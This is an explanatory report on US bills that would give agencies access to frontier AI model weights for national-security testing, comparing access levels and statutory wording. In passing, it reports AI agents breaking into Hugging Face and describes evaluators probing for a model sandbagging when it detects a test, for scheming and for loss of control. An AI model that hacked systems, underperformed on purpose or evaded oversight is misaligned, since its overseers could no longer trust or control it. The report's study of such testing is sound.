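# Government access to frontier AI model weights for national-security testing: legal mandates and their design

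## What model weights are and how governments test frontier models

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The US and British governments test them for abilities that could threaten national security, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. In the United States, this testing depends on voluntary agreements with developers. Several bills in Congress would replace these agreements with a legal duty, and one would let a federal department demand a model's weights, which together with some code amount to the model itself. Congress had enacted none of these bills by early December 2026.

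### Weights

A language model is a neural network: a very long calculation that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its basic unit, the artificial neuron, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the incoming signals and the w's are the weights, though in everyday use the word "weights" also covers the constant b. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws from a Washington think tank, gives a similar definition, in which weights scale the signals that pass between neurons and so determine the final output. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights or more.

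Computers set these numbers through training. They run the network on enormous amounts of text, measure the error in its predictions, and repeatedly adjust the weights slightly to reduce it. Later rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. The developer then freezes the weights and stores them in ordinary computer files.

Training a model takes vast amounts of computing, but anyone with a copy of the weights can skip it. They can run the model without the training data or the developer's consent, as long as they also have the code that specifies the order of the arithmetic and enough suitable chips. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a single commercial disk. Someone with a copy can also train the model further, for instance to remove its refusals. Many developers filter their products with separate programs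 that scan questions and answers, but these programs do not come with the weights.

A developer that catches a customer misusing its service can close the account or change the model, because the model runs on machines the developer controls. Stolen weights can run on the thief's machines without any connection to the developer. The theft also leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice it, and even if the police seize one copy, nobody can show that it was the only one. The loss is effectively permanent. Each additional holder of the weights, including a government agency, is another place they can be stolen from.

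### What a national-security evaluation is

A national-security evaluation tests a model for capabilities or behaviour that could threaten a state. Most of the work concerns cyberattack, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control, meaning that a model acts against its operators' instructions or evades their oversight. Evaluators usually want to finish before the developer releases the model. The US testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body.)

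An evaluator may test what a model can do without safeguards, or whether the safeguards on the finished product work. The results can differ sharply, because a model that refuses every request for malicious software may still be able to write it.

A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, but a failed attempt is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, the evaluator may have given it poor tools or too few attempts, or the model may have performed below its real level. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in favour of licensed private testers, argues that nobody can yet say how much testing is enough to call a system safe. Much of the case for deeper access comes from this uncertainty about failed tests.

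### Levels of access

Suppose an agency wants to know whether a new model could help an attacker get into an organisation's network. It builds a practice network, sealed off from real systems, with a public web server, some office computers behind it and a database holding a marked file. An evaluator gives the model a command line on an outside machine and tells it to fetch the file. A small program relays the model's commands to the network and returns the results, and the evaluator records how far the model gets in, say, fifty attempts. What the agency learns depends on its access to the model.

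Through the ordinary interface, the evaluator has the same access as any customer. It can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model's internals, which is known as black-box access. The model may well refuse the task, or a filter may cut it off. The evaluator then disguises the request, for example by presenting the break-in as a classroom exercise or splitting it into harmless-looking steps. This is a fair test of how well the released product resists an attacker. It cannot show whether a model that refuses would be able to attack the network, because refusal and inability both score zero.

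Safeguards-off access removes most of that ambiguity. The developer supplies a version with its refusals reduced or its filters switched off, still through an interface, and the evaluator runs the same fifty attempts. NIST reports that developers frequently give CAISI such models. The score is then a better measure of the model's ability, whether it reached the database twelve times or never got past the web server. But the test does not show how much better the model would do after extra training in network intrusion, which a hostile state would presumably try if it had stolen the weights. The evaluator also has to trust the developer that, apart from the safeguards, this is the model the public will get.

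Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a smaller set of examples. A developer can offer this through an interface too. The evaluator uploads the examples, the developer's machines adjust the model, and the evaluator queries the result without seeing the weights. For the network test, the evaluator might upload several hundred worked break-ins from other practice networks and then repeat the fifty attempts. A large jump in the score would suggest that someone who stole the weights could get the same improvement cheaply. The developer still chooses which training methods to offer, and the examples pass through its systems. An agency could not upload classified attack techniques unless the developer had staff with security clearances and machines approved to receive them.

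White-box access means that evaluators can inspect or alter the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes an input. They can do this on the developer's premises and leave with results but no copy of the model. If the model failed the network test, they could record its activations during the failed attempts and look for a pattern that also appears when someone tells the model it is being tested. They could then suppress that pattern and run the attempts again. A higher score would suggest, but not prove, that the model had been underperforming. The evidence on how much such methods add in practice is contested. The agency cannot work out of the developer's sight on the premises, where the developer owns the machines, can log each command and can end the visit.

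Custody means the agency holds its own copy of the weights on systems it controls. It could test the model on a replica of a real military network, including classified details of the network's weak points, without the developer learning what it tried or found. It could repeat the test six months later, when someone had devised a better method of attack. But the agency would learn little about the product customers use, since the filters, account checks and monitoring remain with the developer, and its copy would go out of date with the next update. It would also need chips and engineers to run the model, and it would have to keep the weights secure.

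White-box testing on the developer's premises and government custody allow the same operations on the weights, but differ in who controls the machines. Evaluators' need to look inside a model therefore does not establish that the government needs a copy. Classified testing does not necessarily require government custody either, because a developer could in principle install a model on a classified system while keeping control of the files. NIST's May 2026 announcement provides for testing in classified environments and does not mention weights.

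Testers cannot learn some things from a model at any level of access, such as which employees can copy its weights. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for private audits of AI developers, therefore ask for staff interviews, governance records and details of training as well as model internals. They would give auditors deeper access when an audit is meant to provide more assurance, and they suggest showing some sensitive material only to part of the audit team, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement.

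### The agencies

CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department and is the government's main point of contact with AI companies for testing. As of June 2026, Congress had not formally authorised it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, so it exists at the executive branch's discretion. The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers signals intelligence and protects the government's national-security systems. The Department of Energy oversees the laboratories that design and maintain US nuclear weapons, including Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore. Their staff can check a model's answers about such weapons against classified knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models for the British government.

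CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, through which experts from across the U.S. government advise on its evaluations. DeepLearning.AI's *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* lists the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health among its members.

### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

The Trump administration came into office opposed to new AI rules. CSIS links the administration's growing concern about frontier models to the restricted release of Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026. Mythos could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own.

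- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, under which developers must notify the government when they train very large models.
- August 2024: The US AI Safety Institute announces testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, a date given in MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.
- June 2025: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renames the institute CAISI.
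- 29 September 2025: Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduce in the U.S. Senate the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, numbered S. 2938.
- 5 May 2026: CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- 2 June 2026: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register printed as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).
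- 12 June 2026: An export directive bars non-US citizens from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models; the government later lifted its restrictions, as Third Way's *Check Before Launch* notes.
- July 2026: Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan bring to the U.S. House of Representatives the *FRONTIER Act* (2026).
- 10 November 2026: Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduce the American AI Security Act.
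- 1 December 2026: Democrats are due to take over both chambers in January, and Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, report Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

### Four positions

The most demanding approach is to legally require developers to hand over the weights, as S. 2938 would do when the Secretary of Energy requests them.

Other proposals would require developers to provide access to their models but not to deliver the weights. The American AI Security Act would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Access can mean several of the levels described above, most of which don't involve moving the weights.

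The current US arrangement is voluntary. It consists of the CAISI agreements and Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to offer early access and disclaims any mandatory licensing.

Other proposals would require developers to admit government-approved private evaluators. The draft that led to the FRONTIER Act would have CAISI license these evaluators and require large developers to give them "sufficient access to company materials", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, describes a bill circulated by Anthropic under which evaluators would be registered with the Commerce Department. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published the outline of another bill on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan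 AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, quotes Maloy as promising outside checks on the companies' work.

Someone can hold more than one of these positions. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed pairing independent testing with a government power to block unsafe models, and having evaluators work inside the companies with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

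Supporters of a duty to deliver weights have to show that evaluators can learn something from the weights that they cannot learn through an interface, and that an agency can protect the weights from theft. Unless existing statutes already give the government what it wants, supporters also need a mandate that would survive constitutional and trade-secret challenges. Anyone who favours compulsory testing, with or without weights, must decide which models to cover and how long a review may delay a release. The proposals also differ over what the government may do with a model once it has access, and who would check, because a model that can break into networks is both a danger to measure and a useful tool for a signals intelligence agency.

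## The case for a legal duty to hand over the weights

A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to make it look good to examiners. Under a voluntary agreement, the developer can decide which version they test, how far they may look inside it and when they have to stop. Supporters of a legal duty want the examiner to make those decisions. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, quotes a letter in which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal told congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". When the two introduced their bill a year earlier, Blumenthal accused AI companies of having "rushed to market with products that are unsafe for the public", often without basic testing, and said he wanted a federal body to scrutinise the models (*Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans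 First*, Senator Hawley's office, 2025).

Companies can also back out of promises. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that relies largely on voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). The White House called the accord "morally binding", but Blumenthal replied at a Senate hearing on 30 September that companies could choose to stop being "morally bound" (Krishnan, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, 2026). Governments can also reverse their policies, as Trump did when he rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI soon after returning to office (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*). A statute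 would bind the companies until Congress repealed it, whoever was president.

Supporters also point to government knowledge that companies lack. The *Department of Energy AI Act*, a 2024 U.S. Senate bill, states in its findings that the department's nuclear security arm has the "foremost datasets in the world on nuclear deterrence and strategic weapons". It also lists 17 national laboratories with more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, and classified computers that already serve the nuclear stockpile. Government testers cannot type questions drawn from that classified material into a company's ordinary service.

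Distrust of developers and the weakness of voluntary promises are good reasons to make testing compulsory, but Congress could do that and leave the weights with the developers. The need to test with classified knowledge is a stronger reason for the government to have a copy. But a developer could keep control of its files even during a classified test, so holding a copy would mainly make the government more independent of the developer. Neither Hawley nor Blumenthal mentioned weights in his statement introducing the bill, and most of their public case is for compulsory testing.

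### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

The bill itself, S. 2938, goes further than those statements by Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat.

**Who is covered.** The U.S. Senate text applies to any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a disputed measure. The Secretary of Energy may propose a different definition, which takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. A covered developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. That includes a company that buys a model and probably one that extensively retrains another developer's open model, though the bill does not define substantial modification.

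**What developers must supply.** Every covered developer must participate in a new evaluation programme at the Department of Energy. It must also give the Secretary, "on request", the materials and information necessary to carry out the programme. These may include:

- the system's underlying code
- the data used in training
- the "model weights or other adjustable parameters"
- the interface engine or other implementation of the system, roughly the software through which people and programs use the model
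- detailed information about the training, the architecture and other aspects of the system

The training data would let evaluators check whether the model had studied, say, papers on nerve agents, or had already seen the test questions.

A developer must provide these materials only if the Secretary requests them. A Secretary who preferred voluntary testing could simply never request them, so the statute would protect less against a change of administration than its supporters might hope. The request must also be for something "necessary", and the bill does not state who decides that. A developer could argue in court that the department did not need the weights because an interface was enough. If it lost, it might owe fines for every day it had withheld them.

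The bill also does not specify how a developer must "provide" the weights. The natural reading is that the department receives a copy. A cautious Secretary might accept a sealed machine on the developer's premises instead, but the developer would have no right to insist on it.

Nobody may deploy a covered system without complying with these duties. Deploying means releasing the system, selling it or otherwise giving access to it outside the developer's custody, and expressly includes open-source release. It does not include a company's internal use of its own model.

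Anyone who breaks the duties or the ban faces a fine of at least $1 million for each day of the violation. The bill sets no maximum fine and provides no appeal procedure. For a company with a finished product and paying customers waiting, the ban on release may well hurt more than the minimum fine.

The department would have 90 days after enactment to set up the programme. The duties have no separate start date, and PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, reads them as applying from enactment. A company that wanted to release a model in the second month might therefore have no programme to join and no clear way to comply.

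The programme must "offer standardized and classified testing". Its methods must match or exceed the jailbreaking techniques (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) that the department expects to see outside the laboratory. Its red teams, the testers who play the attacker, must have expertise comparable to that of sophisticated malicious actors. Where feasible, the department must also arrange classified assessments by independent third parties. Each participant gets a formal report on the risks and safety measures the testers identified.

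The programme looks for evidence of "adverse AI incidents", which include not only cyberattacks and weapons but also threats to critical infrastructure, scheming (a model deceiving the people who design or operate it), and significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. The term also covers loss of control, which includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions. Read literally, that would include a chatbot ignoring a request to answer in French. Because the Secretary may request whatever the programme needs, this broad scope could be used to justify many requests, including for weights.

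Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary must send Congress a detailed recommendation for permanent federal oversight, and update it at least once a year. If the department used its full 90 days to set up, it would have about nine months to test models and write the first version. The recommendation must cover standards, certification and licensing, outline automated monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing, and consider whether a new agency is needed. The programme must also develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". It ends seven years after enactment unless Congress renews it.

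### Gaps in the text

The bill's opening section calls for a "secure testing and evaluation program", but no later clause sets a security standard for the weights. The most obvious objection to delivery is that someone could steal them, and the department could end up holding several companies' most valuable files. The bill leaves their protection entirely to the Secretary.

The bill does not require the department to return or delete the weights after a test, after the developer retires the model or after the programme closes in its seventh year. It also has no confidentiality rule. General federal trade-secret law would still bind officials, but the bill does not specify whether the independent assessors could handle the weights or what they would have to promise first.

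The word "necessary" limits what the Secretary may request, but not what the government may do with the files once it has them. Under this text, the department could keep a model for its own research or lend it to an intelligence agency, unless another law prohibited it. Taking property and searching a company's records also raise constitutional questions, which tighter terms on use and return might make easier to answer.

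The bill sets no deadline for a review and no standard that a model must meet. Suppose two companies each finish a model above the threshold. The first supplies everything the Secretary requests, and the testers find that its model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. The department sends the company a report, but nothing in the bill stops it from releasing the model the next day. The second company has a harmless model but refuses to hand over the weights. It cannot legally release the model, and it owes at least $1 million a day.

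The missing deadline could hurt the first company as well. It has to answer each request before it may release its model, and the text sets no limit on how long the requests can continue. An official determined to stop a dangerous model could keep asking for more training data, though a court might eventually decide that the programme did not need it. A formal power to block the model, with a time limit and a requirement to give reasons, would be fairer to the company and more useful to the official.

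Several accounts have made the bill sound stricter than it is. The headline of Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) suggests that the department would approve models. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported that developers would have to submit models for testing before putting them on the market. MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, an endorsement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the duty similarly.

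The testing claim is partly right. Participation is compulsory, and a Secretary could reasonably treat a test as part of it. But the bill does not define participation or require a test to finish before release, and no official approves a model at any point. The bill mentions licensing only as a subject for the department's recommendation, which Congress would have to turn into law.

### MIRI's assessment

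The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. MIRI's post *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), written in a personal capacity, argues for the bill more fully than its sponsors did. It supports requiring developers to disclose "essentially all information about the system and how it was created" before deployment, because the government needs to know what companies are building before it can decide what to do. The post also praises the bill's focus on weaponisation, loss of control and scheming, and its requirement for a permanent plan.

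This argument supports delivery as a source of general awareness, and for that purpose the disclosures must provide more than they would for a test of one particular danger. They are also less automatic than the argument implies, since a participating developer that has received no request may deploy without supplying anything further.

MIRI sees the bill as a first step that would not by itself prevent the premature development of superintelligence. It thinks the bill would build the department's technical skill, give Congress regular reports, and make the United States more credible in international negotiations. The bill would also set a precedent for imposing costs, "even small ones", on AI development, and companies that oppose the bill may fear that precedent more than the costs.

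The post criticises the bill for lacking any international element. Because superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone, MIRI wants the permanent plan to cover how the US government could be confident that nobody abroad is building it unsafely, most likely through agreements whose parties can verify compliance. The post also criticises the bill for not requiring disclosure before training begins or before a company starts using a model internally, since a dangerous system could do harm inside the company long before any customer sees it.

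The text partly answers MIRI's complaint about timing. It defines a developer to include someone who takes steps to start a training run, and the duty to supply materials on request does not depend on deployment. The Secretary could therefore arguably demand the weights of a finished model that the company was using only internally. But the company might reply that the model was not for use in commerce, and the Secretary would first have to learn that the model existed. Because nobody has to report a training run or an internal launch, the complaint is still largely valid.

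MIRI does not discuss how the department would protect the weights, which is surprising given how worried MIRI is about dangerous AI spreading.

Reactions to the clause on nationalisation show how far supporters and critics disagree about the programme's purpose. MIRI welcomes the clause as evidence that the senators take superintelligence seriously. A discussion draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act of March 2026, would create an evaluation programme of the same name at the Department of Energy, according to a summary from her office. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) lists the study of nationalisation among the provisions that it thinks would irreparably damage American technological leadership. If the department asking for a company's weights was also studying whether to nationalise the industry, the company would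 have good reason to worry about both the request and the study.

### Two bills from 2024

An earlier bill on federal testing dealt with several of the problems that S. 2938 leaves open. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) on 19 December 2024. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, and it also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

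Under S. 5616, officials would design an evaluation for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, and the developer would run it and send them the results. The evaluation would compare what someone could do with the model to what the same person could do without it. Officials could then prohibit deployment if they found that the developer had not sufficiently reduced the risks. They would have to explain their decision, and the developer could request another review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

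S. 5616 did not expressly require developers to deliver weights. It mentioned them as something the evaluation should be able to assess, and a developer could do that assessment on its own machines. But the head of the office could also request "such additional materials" as the official "considers necessary" for a review. That phrase could cover the weights, and it gave the official more discretion than the word "necessary" in S. 2938, because a developer contesting a request would have to challenge the official's judgement as well as the need. S. 5616 directed the office to adopt procedures for protecting proprietary and sensitive information. It also called for cybersecurity standards for model weights, but those standards would have bound developers, not the office.

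The Department of Energy AI Act, which Senator Joe Manchin published in 2024, would have had the department assess whether AI systems could reveal classified information, help make nuclear weapons, write malicious software, deceive their operators or act on their own against human intentions. But it placed no duty on developers, so they would not have had to hand over weights. The department would instead have sought partnerships with private companies and built its own models.

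| | S. 2938 (2025) | S. 5616 (2024) | Department of Energy AI Act (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers deliver weights? | Yes, if the Secretary of Energy requests them | Not expressly, though a request for "additional materials" could cover them | No |
| Who runs the tests? | Department of Energy | The developer, using a government design | Department of Energy |
| Can officials block a model over its results? | No | Yes | No |
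| Deadline for a review | None | 90 days | No formal review |
| Daily fine | At least $1 million | At most $1 million | None |
| Funding the bill would authorise | None | $50 million | $2.4 billion a year for five years, for a much wider research programme |

S. 2938 makes the strongest demand for materials but gives officials no power to act on what they find. It also authorises no money for the work, as Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) points out, although the department would need expensive computers and specialist staff to make use of a frontier model's weights. S. 5616 was in some ways harsher, with up to ten years in prison for anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model, but it told developers much more about what to expect. It also included a power to block dangerous models without requiring a routine transfer of weights, so the two do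 not have to go together.

### The push for a vote

S. 5616 lapsed two weeks after its introduction, when that Congress ended. S. 2938 has had longer but has made little visible progress. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on the day it was introduced, and a June 2026 copy of *S. 2938*, from the bill tracker LegisLetter, still listed that as the latest action. Blackburn, who chaired a Commerce subcommittee, had joined as a cosponsor in March. According to Chemical Facility Security News, her support might be enough to bring the bill up in committee, although industry opposition could still stop it.

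The sponsors tried again in September 2026, writing to congressional leaders that Congress could not put off legislating on frontier AI risks much longer. The senators' letter cited "rogue AI agent swarms" that had hacked into public websites and systems. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code. But Solender reported on 15 September that House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that his chamber would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ran past the election, and Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax. Separate bipartisan talks on AI safety had stalled in the Senate by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

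The next day Hawley promoted a different remedy. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* describes his plan to make companies liable for harm caused by agents they design recklessly, and to let prosecutors charge companies that know their agents can commit crimes but fail to build reasonable safeguards. A company could meet those obligations without giving the government access to its models.

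S. 2938, still pending in early December 2026, will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, and its supporters would then have to reintroduce it. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues, four short of the 60 votes that most legislation needs. Trump could also veto any bill that passes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan openings on frontier-model safety but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

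Early signs point more towards some kind of compulsory evaluation than towards delivery of weights. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, told reporters in November that his priorities included "robust third-party evaluation requirements". Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee while S. 2938 was before it, hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk, WFTV reported. Neither called for the government to hold the weights.

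## The case for compulsory access to the model without a duty to deliver the weights

A law could make testing before release compulsory and still leave the weights with the developer. Supporters of this approach distrust voluntary promises as much as the sponsors of S. 2938 do, but they would require less of developers. If an agency can learn what it needs through an interface with the safeguards off, or at a terminal on the developer's premises, giving the government a copy of the weights mainly creates another place they could be stolen from.

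The 2024 bill S. 5616 would have left the testing itself to the developer, an arrangement Senator Hassan's office called a "take-home test" in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. Under the main proposals of 2026, government testers would examine the model themselves. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argued in November for "actually looking at these models before they're deployed", MeriTalk reported. He thinks outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. The need for clearances is a good reason to have government testers, whether or not the developer hands over the weights.

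Supporters also want rules that companies can predict. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Warner's office, describes an August letter in which Senator Mark Warner of Virginia and four other Democrats questioned the administration's "unpredictable oversight" of frontier models and its opaque standards for judging their risk. The administration's testing framework was voluntary, but in June the administration had used an export directive to bar non-US citizens from two Anthropic models. A developer might reasonably prefer a legal duty with a deadline to a voluntary scheme run by officials who can restrict its product without warning. The certainty it gained would depend on the terms of the duty, which differ considerably between the bills.

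### The American AI Security Act

Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, announced the American AI Security Act on 18 September 2026 and introduced it on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, it would direct the Commerce Department to write regulations for "covered foundation models" in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which people build other products.)

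Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, before its first release and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. MeriTalk's account does not mention loss of control. Gottheimer and Lawler had announced a separate bill on rogue agents, the Stop Rogue AI Act, on 9 September. It calls for NIST guidelines on discovering and controlling AI agents, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

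The NSA would have 30 days for its review and could take 30 more. The developer would then generally have to implement the agency's recommendations before deploying the model. This would give the NSA much more power than S. 2938 would give its testers, because a bad test result could not stop a release under that bill. If the NSA could recommend that a model not be released, it would in effect have the power to license models.

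The time limit protects the developer. If a company submits a model on 1 March, the NSA has until 31 March to complete the required review, or until 30 April if it takes the extension. If the NSA misses the deadline, the company may deploy the model. The company can therefore plan a launch for May, which it could not safely do under S. 2938.

But the company also has less reason to help the testers. If it supplied a faulty interface on the first day and repaired it on the twenty-fifth, the NSA would have five days left before it needed the extension. The regulations would have to start the clock only when the access worked, and probably pause it while the agency waited for answers. They would also have to specify what kind of access the developer owed. One administration might accept an interface, and the next might rewrite the rule to demand weights.

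### Warner's two bills

In July 2026, U.S. Senator Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S. 5061). The bill would require providers to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to a frontier model at least 21 days before putting it on the market. The law firm King & Spalding, in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), called this "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime". The NSA would test the model and send the provider guidance, but the provider could ignore the guidance and would not have to wait for the tests to finish before releasing the model.

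A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within NIST would work out how to identify capabilities that pose a serious risk. NIST, the Commerce and Treasury secretaries, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency would each choose members. The Commerce Secretary would add outside experts, some from AI companies. Members would need top-secret clearances and have to stay out of decisions that could directly and materially benefit them or their employers.

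A provider that broke the bill's access rule would owe at least $100,000 for each day its model was available without the NSA's guidance, which the bill calls voluntary. A provider that gave access on time would owe nothing, even if the NSA never sent guidance. But a provider that missed the deadline could keep accumulating fines until the guidance arrived, and the NSA has no deadline for sending it.

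The Attorney General would first have to give the provider seven days to withdraw the model from the market and give the NSA access. A company that sells a model through its own service could do this, but one that had published its weights for download could not, because other people would already have copies.

S. 5061 went to the Senate Commerce Committee on 21 July, according to the page *Improve the tracking and processing of security and safety incidents* on the bill tracker PolicySoup. Warner then took up a successor, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, with Senators Brian Schatz and Andy Kim. The successor would create a safety board in the Commerce Department and require access 45 days before release, more than twice the lead time in the July bill.

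On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass the new bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, objected, as Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. Because one objection was enough, the failure doesn't show how many senators would have voted for the bill. Two days later Warner promised to keep pushing. On the day of the objection, Trump hosted AI executives at the White House, and House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

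### What "access" would oblige a developer to do

Suppose Congress passes a law that requires developers to give the NSA "access to the model" without defining the phrase. A developer offers an interface to a version of the model without safeguards. The NSA replies that it wants the weights.

The developer could point to the ordinary meaning of "access." Millions of people have access to an AI model without possessing it, just as a reader has access to a rare book that never leaves the library. When Congress wants officials to leave with copies, it can write that into the law, as it did in the federal food-safety law that requires companies to let inspectors "have access to and copy" certain records. A judge might also hesitate to read such a general word as requiring a company to surrender its most valuable property.

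The NSA could answer that a model consists of its weights and some code, so someone who can only exchange messages with it has access only to its outputs. It could also appeal to the law's purpose. If Congress wanted to know whether a model could enable a serious cyberattack, it presumably cared about what a thief could do with the model after training it further, and testers cannot find that out through an ordinary interface.

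This second argument is a good one, but it doesn't establish that the agency needs its own copy. The developer could offer to let officials retrain the model and inspect its weights on the developer's machines. The NSA would then have to show why it needed custody of the weights, perhaps because it wanted to use classified material that the developer could not receive. A court would probably not order delivery based on the word "access" alone, though it might well order inspection.

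Supporters of compulsory testing have more reason to worry that a mandate will secure too little access. A reluctant developer could argue that a customer account, with every refusal and filter in place, counts as "access to the model". Developers already frequently give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards under voluntary agreements, so a carelessly drafted mandate could entitle the government to less than it gets now.

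Warner's July bill is more specific. It would require a provider to make available "access to the frontier artificial intelligence model", including its "weights, configuration files, runtimes, or software libraries necessary to operate" it. Configuration files hold settings such as the number of layers in the network, and a runtime is the software that executes the model. An interface alone would not satisfy this clause, because it gives no access to the weights.

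It is less clear whether the provider must hand the weights over. The verb is still "make available", and its object is "access". A provider could argue that it complies by letting NSA staff examine and run the files at its offices. It might also rely on the word "or" to offer only some of the listed items. That argument is weaker, because items listed after "including" normally all fall within the duty. King & Spalding reads the list with an "and", and advises companies to prepare for the "secure transfer of sensitive model assets" in case such a requirement comes into force.

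Other parts of the U.S. Senate text help the agency:

- The items are those "necessary to operate" the model, which suggests that the NSA should be able to run it.
- The NSA must set up a secure test-bed where operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, can try a model against their own kinds of systems before release. Researchers and other federal agencies could use it too. This would be difficult if the model never left the developer's premises, though a secure connection might suffice.
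- The rules for a public registry of models must let a provider attest that it "submitted" its model to the test-bed, a word that fits delivery better than a visit.
- The bill covers any model that "could be modified to exhibit" dangerous abilities. The NSA could argue that it has to modify a model to find out.

These provisions give the NSA the better argument for having the weights on its own systems, though a provider could contest it. Warner's bill is therefore closer to S. 2938 than the word "access" suggests, and it shares some of that bill's gaps. The section that creates the duty calls for a secure environment and allows limits on what researchers publish in order to protect proprietary information, but it sets no date for returning or deleting the weights. It also directs the NSA to use computing resources provided under President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump has rescinded.

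| Wording of the duty | Would an interface be enough? | Would inspection on the developer's machines be enough? | Could the agency insist on a copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Access to the model", undefined | Arguably | Very probably | Probably not |
| Access "including" the weights (S. 5061) | No | Arguably | Arguably |
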